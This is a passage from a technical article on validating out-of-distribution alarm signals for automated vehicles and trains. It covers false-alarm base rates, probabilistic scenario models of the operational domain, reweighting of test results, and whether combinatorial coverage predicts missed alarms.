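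An edge-case set is also unrepresentative of the road, because someone chose its scenes for being memorable or difficult. A signal that copes with the hardest scenes may still fail in milder ones, since what people find extreme can be easy for an OOD signal. Dario and colleagues' monitor, for instance, caught far more of the network's errors in heavy fog than in light fog. A clean result on edge cases shows that the signal works in those scenes, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how often the signal will fail on the road.

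If one clip in 10,000 calls for an alarm, though, the team has to go through about three million random clips to find 300. The error rate of the labels also has to be lower than the limit being tested. If 2% of the scenarios are mislabeled, a far lower rate than some of the audits found, those errors could decide whether the signal meets a limit of 1%.

### Rare events and false alarms

As with the lidar scans described earlier, most alarms on the road can be false because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If the signal fires on 95% of out-of-distribution frames and 5% of ordinary ones, and one frame in 10,000 on the road is out-of-distribution, there will be about 526 false alarms for every true one.

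| | Balanced test set | One million frames on the road |
|---|---|---|
| OOD frames | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 9,500 | 95 |
| Ordinary frames | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 500 | 49,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 0.19% |

On the road, about one alarm in 500 is correct. The detector is the same in both columns. Its AUROC and FPR95 are also the same, because neither depends on the proportion of out-of-distribution frames. Someone who reads only the balanced result would expect 19 alarms in 20 to be correct.

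At ten frames per second, a million frames are about 28 hours of driving, and a 5% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary frame in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 31,500 independent ordinary frames without a false alarm.

Requiring three alarms in a row would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, only if false alarms were independent. Consecutive frames look alike, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two. The team therefore has to measure the rate on whole drives, with the same filter that the vehicle uses.

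A balanced set is still an efficient way to measure missed alarms and false alarms separately. To predict how often an alarm on the road will be correct, the team also has to estimate how common out-of-distribution frames are there, and report that estimate next to the result.

### Adding probabilities to the ODD

A scenario set can represent the road only if someone has described how common each situation is. Wiesbrock and Großmann proposed adding this information to the operational design domain (ODD) in 2024, and Wiesbrock's report of September 2026 develops the idea in detail. Their probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) starts with a structured list of the objects and conditions in the domain, divides each property into classes, and assigns a probability to every combination of classes.

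Nobody could enter the probability of every combination by hand. Ten attributes with four values each would require 1,048,575 probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. Wiesbrock's modellers enter only how often each value occurs on its own, which takes 30 numbers in this example, and describe dependencies between attributes as simple functions. They might specify that regional railway lines tend to have more curves than high-speed lines. An algorithm fills in the remaining probabilities. The team can then draw random scenarios, replace classes such as "fast" with exact values, and render the scenarios in a simulator.

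Dependencies between conditions strongly affect how often they coincide. Suppose there is fog in 1% of driving hours and dusk in 5%. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.05% of hours. If half of the fog occurs at dusk, they coincide in 0.5%, ten times as often. Svanberg and Kalisvaart noted that combining triggering events requires estimating how they depend on one another.

Experiments by Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest that even rough probabilities help. They first tested an object detector on sets of images with pairwise, three-way and four-way coverage. The selected images resembled the original data less as the order increased, and the results didn't reproduce the developers' quality figures. They then tested a network that classifies attributes of pedestrians, whose developers reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Selecting images evenly across the classes gave a clearly different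 result. Using the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer to the reported accuracy, and also modelling the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still.

But the pedestrian test sets came from the network's own training data, so the experiment shows that a suitable mix can reproduce the developers' figure, not that it predicts accuracy on new streets. The experiment also measured classification accuracy and didn't involve an OOD signal. It counts against combinatorial sets only for estimating rates. A team that wants to find missed alarms has good reason to include a larger share of rare combinations than occurs on the road.

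Existing test results needn't go to waste. Wiesbrock describes how to reweight them by the probability of each group. In this invented example, the team has 100 scenarios of each kind:

| Kind of scene | Missed alarms | Share of such scenes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 1% | 70% |
| Low sun | 10% | 25% |
| Unknown object in the lane | 30% | 5% |

The plain average is 13.7%, but the weighted rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.7%. Reweighting can't make up for a kind of scene that the set lacks, and it can make a serious weakness look small. Hitting an unknown object may be far worse than braking late in thick fog. Wiesbrock makes a similar point with the example of a train that meets its average requirement for detecting people but misses those with dark skin 200 times as often as those with light skin. He wants separate tests for such groups.

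The same method suits borderline scenarios. A representative sample of 10,000 scenes would contain very few of them, but the team can restrict visibility to between 60 and 250 metres and draw everything else from the probabilities that apply under that condition. This gives a random sample of foggy scenes rather than a hand-picked one. The sample will include an unusual event such as a carnival only if someone has added it to the model.

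Wiesbrock's worked example is a simplified railway line with signals, a station, a wood and two crossing roads. A project on automated trains has tried parts of the approach, but he leaves a detailed trial on a specific AI system and a comparison with conventional methods for future work.

### Whether coverage predicts missed alarms

No published study appears to have shown that a coverage measure predicts how often an OOD signal will miss something in a vehicle in service. The available evidence concerns other systems or other outcomes. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) used combinatorial coverage to select images of handwritten digits that were hard for a network. This supports using coverage to find difficult inputs, at least for digits.

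*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for testing complete driving systems and found that many are not both effective and valid. *TestifAI* makes a narrower criticism, that combinatorial testing in deep learning aims for diverse inputs but doesn't predict what a model will do when several disturbances occur together.

*M$^3$-Test* compares a reduced set of tests with the complete library to see which failures the smaller set exposes and which it misses. A driving team could check a coverage measure the same way in a simulator. Five attributes with four values each give 1,024 combinations, few enough to run them all. If the signal fails to raise an alarm when it should in 30 of them, the team can count how many of the 30 a pairwise set would have found, and compare that with random sets of the same size.

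That would still test the measure only in the simulator. To show that coverage predicts missed alarms on the road, a manufacturer would have to choose several scenario sets with different coverage in advance and run several OOD signals on each. It would then have to record where those signals stay low on the road, using triggers that don't depend on them. If the sets with higher coverage gave a more accurate ranking of the signals, the coverage figure would have some predictive value.
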